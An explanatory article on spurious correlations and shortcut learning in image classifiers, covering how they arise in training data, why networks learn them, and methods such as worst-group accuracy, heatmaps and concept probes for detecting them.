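# Spurious correlations in image training data, and whether classifiers should be allowed to rely on them

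## What is a spurious correlation in a set of images?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one or more labels, such as "cow", "nurse" or "pneumonia". Nearly all classifiers in use today learn from large collections of labeled pictures. Those pictures also contain things the labels don't name. Cows mostly stand on grass, nurses mostly appear in hospitals, and scans from one hospital can carry marks that scans from another lack. Anything that regularly appears with a label can help a classifier predict it. Researchers call such a link a spurious correlation when someone judges that a classifier should not use it, and they call a decision rule that relies on it a shortcut.

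That definition doesn't specify who judges or by what standard, and researchers disagree about both. Most of the disagreement comes from how developers train and test classifiers.

### Training and testing

A programmer can write out the steps for sorting a list of numbers, but there is no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat, as Johnson (2019) explained in a University of Michigan lecture. Developers therefore rely on labelled pictures. Johnson described three steps: collect images and labels, train a classifier on them, and evaluate it on new images.

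The classifier is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. For each training picture the formula produces a guess, and a loss function turns the guess into a penalty, larger the worse the guess. The training procedure then changes the parameters a little at a time to bring the penalties down. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, describe the standard goal as the lowest average penalty over the training set. For *n* pictures it comes to

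$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

where *x* is a picture, *y* its label, *θ* the parameters and *ℓ* the loss. Every picture counts equally. The formula has no term for the part of the picture that the evidence came from, so a developer who wants the classifier to go by the animal and ignore the field has nowhere to write that down.

Developers keep some of the pictures out of training and test the classifier on those, since it could otherwise score well by memorising. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that developers may do anything they like with the training set and use the test set to rank competing models.

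Developers usually take care to draw the held-out pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets held a similar mix of writers. Shuffling makes sense because most learning methods assume that both sets are samples from one distribution. But it also carries every peculiarity of the collection into the test set. For example, about the same proportion of cows will stand on grass in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

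### A thousand cows and camels

Suppose a developer has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, and 95% of each show the animal in its usual setting, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal is the core feature, the part of the image that the label is meant to name. The ground is an incidental feature, which is anything else in the image that correlates with the label. Calling a feature incidental does not imply that using it is wrong. "Context" is a wider term for the whole scene, including the objects and clothing around the thing or person. A group is the set of images that share both a label and an incidental feature, so this collection has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

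Now take the crudest possible rule: answer "cow" if the ground is green and "camel" if it is beige, whatever is standing on it.

| Group | Pictures | Correct answers from the ground rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 |

The rule classifies 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, or 95%, without using any information about the animals, but it gets all 50 mismatched pictures wrong. Testing the rule on held-out pictures does not reveal this failure. If the developer sets aside 200 pictures at random, about 190 will show the usual pairing, so the rule will again score about 95%. A classifier that used only the animal's shape and got 93% right in every group would rank below it.

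Worst-group accuracy is one way to detect this. It is the lowest accuracy found when each group is scored separately. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) recommends it as a guide to performance when the test pictures are heavily skewed towards the hardest group. The ground rule's worst-group accuracy is 0% and the shape rule's is 93%, which reverses their ranking.

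Trained classifiers can show gaps of this kind. Sagawa and colleagues built a set called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard network with standard training scored 97.3% on average but 60.0% on its worst group. They also trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, using 162,770 training pictures, of which just 1,387 showed blond men. It scored 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group, which is worse than random guessing. These results show that a classifier can have high average accuracy and still do very badly on one group. They date from 2019 and cover one type of network, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current systems.

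Worst-group accuracy cannot detect a shortcut that nobody suspects, because someone must first think of the incidental feature and record it for every test picture. The groups are also coarse, so the accuracy for a group can depend on which species it contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell noticeably when the mix of species changed within Waterbirds' smallest group, waterbirds on land.

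A distribution shift is a difference between the images a developer trained a model on and the images people later give it. The ground rule's average score is the share of pictures that show the usual pairing, so it changes whenever a shift changes that share. The score drops to 50% if half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass, and to 5% if only 5% of the animals are in their usual setting. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine one batch of pictures with 80% of the cows on pasture and another, from a different country, with 90%. The link between cow and grass is strong in both batches, but its strength varies, and they take this variation as the sign that a classifier should discard the link. A developer who pools the two batches before training loses the information that the link varies between them.

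The cow-and-camel example is an illustration, though it is easy to mistake for an experiment. Arjovsky and colleagues introduce it as a thought experiment but narrate it like a lab report, with a bewildered team finding out what its network has done. Bell and Wang (2026) call it a case study in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns it into a test, but without photographs. The "cows" and "camels" are simulated lists of numbers, in which the part standing for the background is scaled to a hundred times the size of the part standing for the animal.

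The story has some basis in real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows pictures of cows alongside the tags, or descriptive words, that an image-tagging service returned for them. The service tagged a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the leading tags included "water", "beach" and "seashore", and "cow" was missing. These examples are evidence that the problem occurs, but there are only a handful of them and none shows a camel. The story's figures of 95% and 0% were calculated rather than measured.

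### When the labels are phrases

The classifiers discussed so far have a fixed list of labels and a set of examples for each. A vision-language model instead learns from images paired with text, and can match pictures to phrases or, in many newer systems, answer questions about them. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that set the pattern for the matching kind. Its training data was 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text gathered from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. Each training step takes a batch of *N* pairs and adjusts both networks to make the lists similar for the *N* true pairs and dissimilar for the other *N*² − *N* combinations of an image with a text.

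Anyone can then turn the model into a classifier by writing a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". The model compares a picture with each phrase, and the best match gives the label. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training examples from the collection being classified. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way, equalling a well-known earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

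The wording of the phrase matters. The word "boxer" alone could mean an athlete or a breed of dog, and Radford and colleagues found that adding "a type of pet" helped on a collection of cats and dogs. They also see a more general advantage in phrases, which can name a concept directly. A photograph usually contains many things, so a classifier that learns only from examples has to infer which of them the label refers to.

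That may not solve the problem with grass. The model still learns the word "cow" from pictures of cows in their usual surroundings, and the text beside a web photograph may be about the farm or the holiday as much as the animal. The groups are also much harder to count. A developer can sort a thousand photographs by hand in an afternoon, but can only guess what proportion of 400 million pairs show cows on sand.

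### What "spurious" means in statistics

Two events are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so that *P*(*A* and *B*) is greater than *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B*). In the collection above, cows appear in half the pictures and so does grass. If the two were independent, they would appear together in 25% of the pictures, but they appear together in 47.5%. The term "spurious" is older than image classifiers, and statisticians use it more narrowly. They call a correlation spurious when neither thing causes the other and the association comes from chance or a common cause.

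Chance can produce strong correlations if one looks at enough pairs of variables. Rafalab's *Association Is Not Causation*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, simulates a million pairs of unrelated variables with 25 observations each. The strongest correlation is 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and anyone who saw only that pair would think the two variables were related.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains common causes with the usual example of a barometer. A drop in the mercury often comes before a storm because a fall in atmospheric pressure produces both. If the pressure falls, a storm is exactly as likely whether or not the barometer is working. The correlation between barometer and storm is therefore spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is still useful for predicting storms. In a similar example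 from Bell and Wang, the range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both follow the phase of the moon. A model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

Machine-learning authors use the word more loosely. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, begin with the statistical meaning, but their formal definition does not mention causes. It describes an attribute that is "non-predictive" of the label and appears with more than one label, as grass does with 475 cows and 25 camels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be. This seems right, because if all 500 cows had stood on grass and all 500 camels on sand, a rule based on the ground would be no better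 a way of recognising cows, and there would be no mismatched pictures to reveal the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in future as it held in the past.

Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12, about 4%, used a causal definition. The others used a mix of standards, including relevance to the task, performance on new data, resemblance to human judgement and the avoidance of harm.

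A spurious correlation can still be real. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses waterbirds as its running example and notes that they appear on water more often than landbirds do, in the world as well as in the photographs. It calls the background spurious because the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task were instead to sort the birds in the same pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the birds' characteristics would be spurious.

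A bird's background is therefore like a barometer, in that it helps predict something without causing it. Forecasters use barometers freely, yet many developers want a bird classifier to ignore the water, and people may object even more strongly when a classifier guesses someone's job from the room they are in. The question is what could make it wrong for a classifier to use a feature that predicts the label.

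## How do incidental features become tied to labels, and why do classifiers learn them?

Because cows live on grass, even a perfectly random sample of the world's cows would link the label "cow" to grass. Other correlations come from how people take, publish, collect and label pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls the first kind "world-induced" and any that come from a distorted sample "sampling-induced". More careful collection can remove sampling distortions, but it will still reproduce correlations that exist in the world.

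### Photographers and search engines

People choose what to photograph and which pictures to publish, and a search engine's ranking affects which of those pictures other people see first. When a developer collects training pictures by typing a label into a search engine, those choices and the ranking affect which pictures end up in the training data.

Occupations are the best-studied case. In July 2013 Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 jobs and paid three people to label the gender of the people in each image. They compared the 45 jobs with clear enough results with US employment statistics. For a job in which half the workers are women, their statistical model predicted women in about 45% of the pictures (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). There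 was also some evidence, just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.06), that the results exaggerated stereotypes by overstating the majority gender's share of a job. The two effects add up in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel in female-dominated ones. In one extreme case, women made up 27% of US chief executives but 11% of the top 100 images, according to Langston (2015), in *Who's a CEO?*, an article about the study.

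People searching for images add their own skew. Kay and colleagues asked participants to pick one of eight pictures to illustrate a job in a business presentation. Participants tended to pick someone of the job's majority gender. The tendency remained after the researchers controlled for how competent or professional the person in the picture looked. A collection of pictures that people had chosen to use would presumably lean the same way.

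Those search results are now more than 13 years old. Later audits also found gender skews, but not a consistent pattern. Pew Research Center (2018) found men over-represented in a majority of the jobs it examined, with women appearing lower down the page. HR Dive reported that, across about 10,000 US images for 105 jobs, men appeared 60% of the time but held 54% of the jobs. Yet the same results showed more gender diversity, on average, than the jobs really have, contrary to the exaggeration Kay and colleagues had tentatively reported. *Online images amplify gender bias*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, supports the exaggeration finding. It used over a million images covering about 3,500 social categories, such as "nurse" and "banker", and Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias* reports that the images consistently over-represented men or women in the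 stereotyped categories. For national legislatures, *Are Women Visible Enough Online?* found that Google's images mostly matched women's real share of seats, with women under-represented in 20 cases and over-represented in 21.

Labels can become tied to age as well as gender. An analysis of nearly 1.4 million images from five platforms found women shown as younger than men across occupations and social roles, according to Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*. Many search results also don't show the job at all. Of the 239 jobs Pew Research Center started with, only 106 had results in which most of the pictures showed someone doing the work. Results for the others often showed different people, or objects associated with the job. A classifier that learned "plumber" from such results would learn partly from pictures of other people and of objects associated with plumbing.

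### Collection and labelling

Some features that predict a label have nothing to do with the subject of the picture. Suppose one photographer took and signed all the waterbird photographs in a collection, and none of the landbird photographs are signed. The signature then predicts "waterbird" perfectly. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives this hypothetical example and cites real classifiers that relied on photographers' tags. Ye and colleagues point out that chance alone can create such a link in a small collection.

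Annotators, who label the pictures, can also create these links by guessing. Kay and colleagues dropped "firefighter" from their study because a majority of annotators agreed on only 64% of its images. Most of the pictures were dark silhouettes in uniform whose gender nobody could see, but some annotators frequently labelled them "male" anyway. The researchers also dropped "hairdresser" because many of its pictures showed both a hairdresser and a client. They considered asking annotators which person was the hairdresser, but realised that this would invite them to judge whether someone of that person's gender could be one.

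Guesses like these are harder to detect than a signature. If annotators infer "male" from a helmet, a classifier that does the same will agree with the labels, including those in the test set. Even a balanced count of helmets and genders would be wrong, because it would be based on the same guesses.

### When the background is the better evidence

One reason a classifier would use the background when the animal is also in the picture is that the background may be better evidence for the label.

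Take equal numbers of cows and camels and give the classifier two cues. The core cue, the animal's shape, points to the correct label 85% of the time, perhaps because many of the animals are distant or half hidden. The background cue points to the correct label 95% of the time. Assume that the cues are independent given the label, so a misleading background is no more common when the shape is misleading. Out of 10,000 pictures one would expect:

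| Shape points to | Background points to | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Correct label | 8,075 |
| Wrong label | Correct label | 1,425 |
| Correct label | Wrong label | 425 |
| Wrong label | Wrong label | 75 |

The best possible classifier gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds,

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *p* is the cue's reliability. It adds the weights of the cues that point to "cow" and subtracts the weights of those that point to "camel". The shape gets a weight of 1.73 and the background 2.94. With only two cues the larger weight always decides, so this classifier follows the background every time. When the cues disagree, the background is right in 1,425 of 1,850 pictures, or 77%.

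The best possible classifier therefore behaves just like the earlier ground rule, which is right on 95% of pictures and wrong on every mismatched one. A classifier that followed the shape would be right on only 85%. Neither a better training procedure nor more pictures of the same kind can improve on 95%, because relying on the background is the correct solution to the problem the developer set. It becomes a mistake only if the pictures change or if the developer wanted something other than the highest average accuracy.

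If the shape were 98% reliable, its weight would be 3.89, and the classifier would follow it whenever the two cues disagreed. The background would still affect the classifier's confidence, which would be 99.9% when the cues agreed and 72% when they didn't. With a third cue, the background's effect could change some answers.

### Simplicity bias

By the same formula, a perfectly reliable cue has infinite weight, so in the best classifier the background could never outweigh it. Trained networks don't always behave this way. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when a more complicated rule would do as well or better.

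*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives a testable definition of simplicity, in which a feature is simpler if a classifier's boundary between the labels needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. The boundary needs only one piece if all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and all the negative ones on the other. If the labels alternate in five bands, it needs four.

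They also tested the idea with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a vehicle, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the label. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while shuffling the digits destroyed their accuracy. The vehicles were still quite learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the vehicles.

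In another experiment, on artificial data, the simple feature allowed only 95% accuracy, while each of several seven-band features allowed 100%. Networks trained on the banded features alone reached 100% on test data. When the simple feature was added, networks used only that feature and scored about 95%, and a search over four training settings did not fix this. The two-cue calculation can't explain this result, because the networks were less accurate than they could have been on data just like their training data.

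Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer in which training adjusts only the first layer's weights. The data had one single-cut feature and one three-band feature, both perfectly predictive, and many inputs of pure noise. They only hypothesized that backgrounds are simple in this sense, and conjectured that their results apply more widely. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations use partly artificial images because it is hard to say what counts as a separate feature in a natural one.

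Researchers don't agree on what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several candidates, including slow variation across the input and how easily a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. It also distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how strongly it correlates with the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. Without this distinction, "simple" can come to mean just "learned first", and then simplicity can't explain why a model learns some features before others.

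### Perfect, simple core features

Simplicity can't fully explain why classifiers learn incidental features. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) tested whether classifiers would still use the background when the task was as easy as possible. In their tasks, the core features predict the label perfectly, a linear rule can use them, and they look the same in training and in use. The background takes two values, is independent of the core features given the label, and reaches the classifier as a separate input. Linear classifiers still relied on the background, and the researchers traced this to two causes.

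One is geometric. They studied the max-margin classifier, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, or equivalently separates the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest weights it can. They observed that fitting more pictures takes larger weights, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases, though they did not prove this. Mismatched pictures are few, so small weights on the core features are enough for them. It is then cheaper to let the background handle most of the matched pictures than to fit every picture by its core features. If *r* is the size of the core weights needed for the mismatched pictures alone, divided by the size needed for all of them, the weight on the background satisfies

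$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{background}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

when the background takes the values +1 and −1. If *r* is 0.04, for example, the background's weight is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then lowers a picture's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify one that was correct by a margin of 1. As *r* approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero and the reliance disappears.

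The other cause is that training stops too early. In the first steps every picture has about the same penalty, so the majority determines the adjustments and the classifier gives weight to the background. Later steps can remove that weight, but by then the penalties are small, so the corrections are too. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's share of the output, relative to that of the core features, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so increasing *t* from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only halves it. Their upper limit on this share also grows with ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the same log-odds that served as the background's weight in the two-cue example.

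To test whether this happens in real networks, they built a training set with every image on both backgrounds, then added copies of the images whose background matched their label until these outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Copying images doesn't change the geometry of the data, so any extra reliance on the background must come from the training process. Networks trained on the copied set relied more on the background, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line added. The proofs cover only linear classifiers.

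### Competition between features

Recent theoretical work covers networks that have to learn their features. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), the label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither predicts it alone. This relation is the core feature. A third input, representing the background, usually matches the label. The paper proves that a two-layer network learns the background first and exponentially fast. Once the network confidently classifies the examples whose background matches the label, the loss on them nearly vanishes, and so do the updates that would have strengthened the core feature. Accuracy tends to 100% on these examples and 0% on mismatched ones, with about as much training data as the network would need to learn the core feature if the background were absent.

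That proof assumes an extreme correlation, in which the mismatched share shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar found that the network could learn the core feature later and classify both groups correctly, while keeping the background feature in a separate set of neurons. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reaches a similar result about early training when the incidental feature is both frequent and stronger than the core one, but it relies on an approximation in which the network's internal features stay fixed.

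Training choices can change how much a network relies on incidental features. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that networks trained on coloured digits learned colour early and shape later. Smaller batches reduced the reliance on colour, and random noise in the images increased it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that larger training steps also reduced this reliance. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), changing the function that each neuron applies to its input steered networks towards one half or the other of collages that paired a digit with a photograph, but with enough training the networks still relied mainly on the simple features. These tasks were all small and artificial, so they show that the preference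 for simple features can be adjusted, but not how much it would change in a large system trained on photographs.

The amount of training data also affects which rule a classifier learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to predict how, by treating learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus the bits needed to resolve the uncertainty the rule leaves about each picture's label. In the cow and camel example, if a shape rule is 98% reliable and a background rule is 95% reliable, the shape rule saves about 0.145 bits per picture. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description after roughly 6,900 pictures. If it were only 85% reliable, its total description would be longer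 with any number of pictures.

Researchers have tried to predict the size of training set at which a network switches from relying on one feature to relying on another. They used images of digits that carried a colour and, in some versions, a small watermark. They based their predictions on how hard each feature was to learn, measured separately on data where nothing else predicted the label. Predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory behind the predictions assumes that each rule uses entirely separate features, but the networks shifted gradually between rules and mixed them.

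With more data, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the shape of the digit, as a developer would hope. But where the watermarks predicted the label better than the shape did, the networks switched to the watermarks when given still more data. The watermarks took many examples to learn, and simplicity bias had kept the networks from relying on them when there was less data.

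## How can one find out what a classifier is relying on?

Test scores alone may not show whether a network has learned a watermark or the shape of a digit. To find out, researchers alter the pictures, compare groups of pictures or examine the network's internal workings. Most of these methods work much better when they already suspect a particular feature.

### Changing one feature

The most direct test is to change only one feature of a picture and see whether the output changes. Researchers often call the use of shortcuts "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

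*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test on photographs of horses from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright mark near the bottom. The test compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier, a Fisher vector model. The older model no longer recognised a horse once the mark was edited out, and it classified a sports car in a meadow as a horse when the mark was pasted onto the picture. Removing the mark made virtually no difference to the neural network. Yet the two models had almost the same test score for horses, 80.5% and 81.6% average precision.

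Researchers can estimate how much a classifier relies on a feature by editing many pictures and counting how often its label changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues took pictures that a model had not assigned to a certain label, added a feature linked to that label, and counted how many switched to it. They treated the model as relying on the feature if more than 85% switched, and as not relying on it if fewer than 10% did. Other researchers swap the backgrounds behind objects or paste portraits into different settings.

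This kind of test shows that the feature affects the output, if the edit changed nothing else. It can't show whether the classifier ought to use the feature, or how often using it will cause errors in practice.

Software can also generate the edits. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a code and reconstructs the picture from it. They adjusted the code of a face until one classifier's output fell substantially, then gave the altered face to other classifiers. They divided the change in a second classifier's output by the change in the first one's. A value near 1 means the two outputs move together, and 0 means the second doesn't respond.

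The results show that a correlation in the data is weak evidence that a classifier relies on it. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but edits aimed at one had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels, but edits aimed at one had a large effect on the other. To check the method, Cohen and colleagues added 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier to that of a smile classifier. In their example face, the measure for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. This was an easy test because the shortcut they added was itself one of the classifiers they were measuring.

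### Comparing groups

Worst-group accuracy uses real photographs, so it avoids artificial edits, but the labels it needs can be crude. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) records the incidental feature as a yes-or-no value. Background colour and object size don't divide naturally into yes and no, so the study assigns their values arbitrarily. It also considers only one feature at a time. Combining ten such features with two classes would produce 2,048 groups.

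The groups that matter most are usually the smallest. In the earlier collection of cows and camels, a random held-out set of 200 pictures would contain about five cows on sand. If a classifier got three of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from roughly 15% to 95%.

Even a large, well-measured gap doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the background. Cows on beaches might also be farther from the camera, for example. Changing the sand to grass in the same pictures would help separate the two explanations.

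### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each part of a picture by its estimated importance to the output. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides the output among the pixels, so that

$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

where *R* is a pixel's score and *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for the picture. This is how they found the copyright mark. The Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, and the researchers then looked there. The mark had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

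The best-known example of a heatmap exposing a shortcut comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They made the classifier bad on purpose, to test whether people would notice.

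Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course saw ten predictions, including two mistakes: a husky on snow and a wolf with no snow. They then saw the same pictures with explanations that highlighted the parts the classifier had used.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

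The study is evidence that explanations can help people recognise a visible shortcut. It is weaker evidence that they help people find one, because nearly half the students had mentioned snow before seeing any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Later papers sometimes treat the study as a discovery about an existing network. For instance, Adebayo and colleagues describe it as showing that Google's Inception network relied on snow, although Ribeiro and colleagues had used Inception only to supply features for their deliberately flawed classifier.

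Looking at heatmaps one by one is slow, and people can miss patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote software to group similar heatmaps. For horses, it separated pictures in which the Fisher vector model used the horse and rider from those in which it used hurdles or the copyright mark. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that had ignored the mark. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had not found this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 categories.

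*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most heatmap analyses still examine images one at a time, without a statistical test over the whole dataset. It proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by importance and testing whether the rankings differ between models.

### When the user doesn't suspect the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues tested explanations on shortcuts they had planted. They linked one label in each of three image collections (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs) to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then compared models that had learned the shortcut with models that had not.

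When the tag was in the picture, the heatmaps of reliant models highlighted it, but those of clean models often did too. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the four heatmap methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.88 on reliant models and between 0.73 and 0.81 on clean ones, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence of reliance. The difference was larger for hand X-rays, but none of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

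A heatmap cannot highlight a feature that is absent from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a classifier that had learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch. A heatmap of a misclassified picture without the patch could not reveal the cause, but tracing the prediction back to the training pictures did. Adebayo and colleagues were less optimistic about this approach because, in their tests, ranking the most influential training pictures helped only if the user already knew which test pictures to examine.

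They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who hadn't been warned about shortcuts gave the shortcut-reliant model a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but they didn't lead people to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those shown concept-based explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

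*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may detect shortcuts the user doesn't know about. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods, which makes the disagreement hard to settle.

### Concept probes

Concept-based explanations test whether a network relies on something a person can name, such as stripes. A researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, records the network's internal activations for each, and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two sets. The probe defines a direction in the space of activations, and the researcher can then check whether moving the activations in that direction raises the output for "zebra".

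This works only if the probe has learned to detect stripes rather than something that tends to accompany them. Researchers usually check this by measuring the probe's accuracy, but Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show in *Probing the Probes* that accuracy is a poor check. They trained an ordinary probe for each of 148 concepts. For "horse", for example, they then collected pictures that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to detect those mistakes. The second probe's training data included no horses labelled as horses. Even so, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the original concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

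In another experiment, replacing the test pictures' backgrounds with random ones lowered the accuracy of ordinary probes from 83% to 55%. The pictures' artificial look could explain some of that drop, but the accuracy of probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%. Probes can thus rely on spurious correlations, like the classifiers they are supposed to explain. A probe for snow that also responds to pine trees could lead a researcher to blame snow for an effect of the trees.

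### Searching ImageNet

All these methods are easier to use with a suspect in mind. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for suspects across all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Their method had five steps:

1. For each category, they analysed the last layer of a network and found the main ways in which the category's training pictures differed from one another.
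2. For each of the 128 largest patterns of variation, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to strengthen that pattern.
3. They kept the ten patterns whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the category.
4. A person looked at each generated image, the five training pictures that best matched the pattern, and their heatmaps. The person marked the pattern as spurious if all of these pointed to something other than the labelled object.
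5. A second person checked the marked patterns and removed any they disagreed with.

The first person's review took about 13 hours. The final list had 322 features in 233 categories. One of the features was the bird feeder, visible in about 15% of the hummingbird pictures.

The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained a feature without the labelled object. This avoided the problems of masking, which can leave an object's outline visible or hide too much of the picture. They found photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird that four networks all labelled "hummingbird". The networks also labelled graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala".

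Neuhaus and colleagues call this a "spurious class extension": an incidental feature is enough to make the classifier apply a label to things the label doesn't describe. A classifier that labels empty feeders "hummingbird" can still recognise every hummingbird in the test set, and the error won't lower its score if the set contains no empty feeders. Sometimes the feature overrides a correct label, as when the networks labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird".

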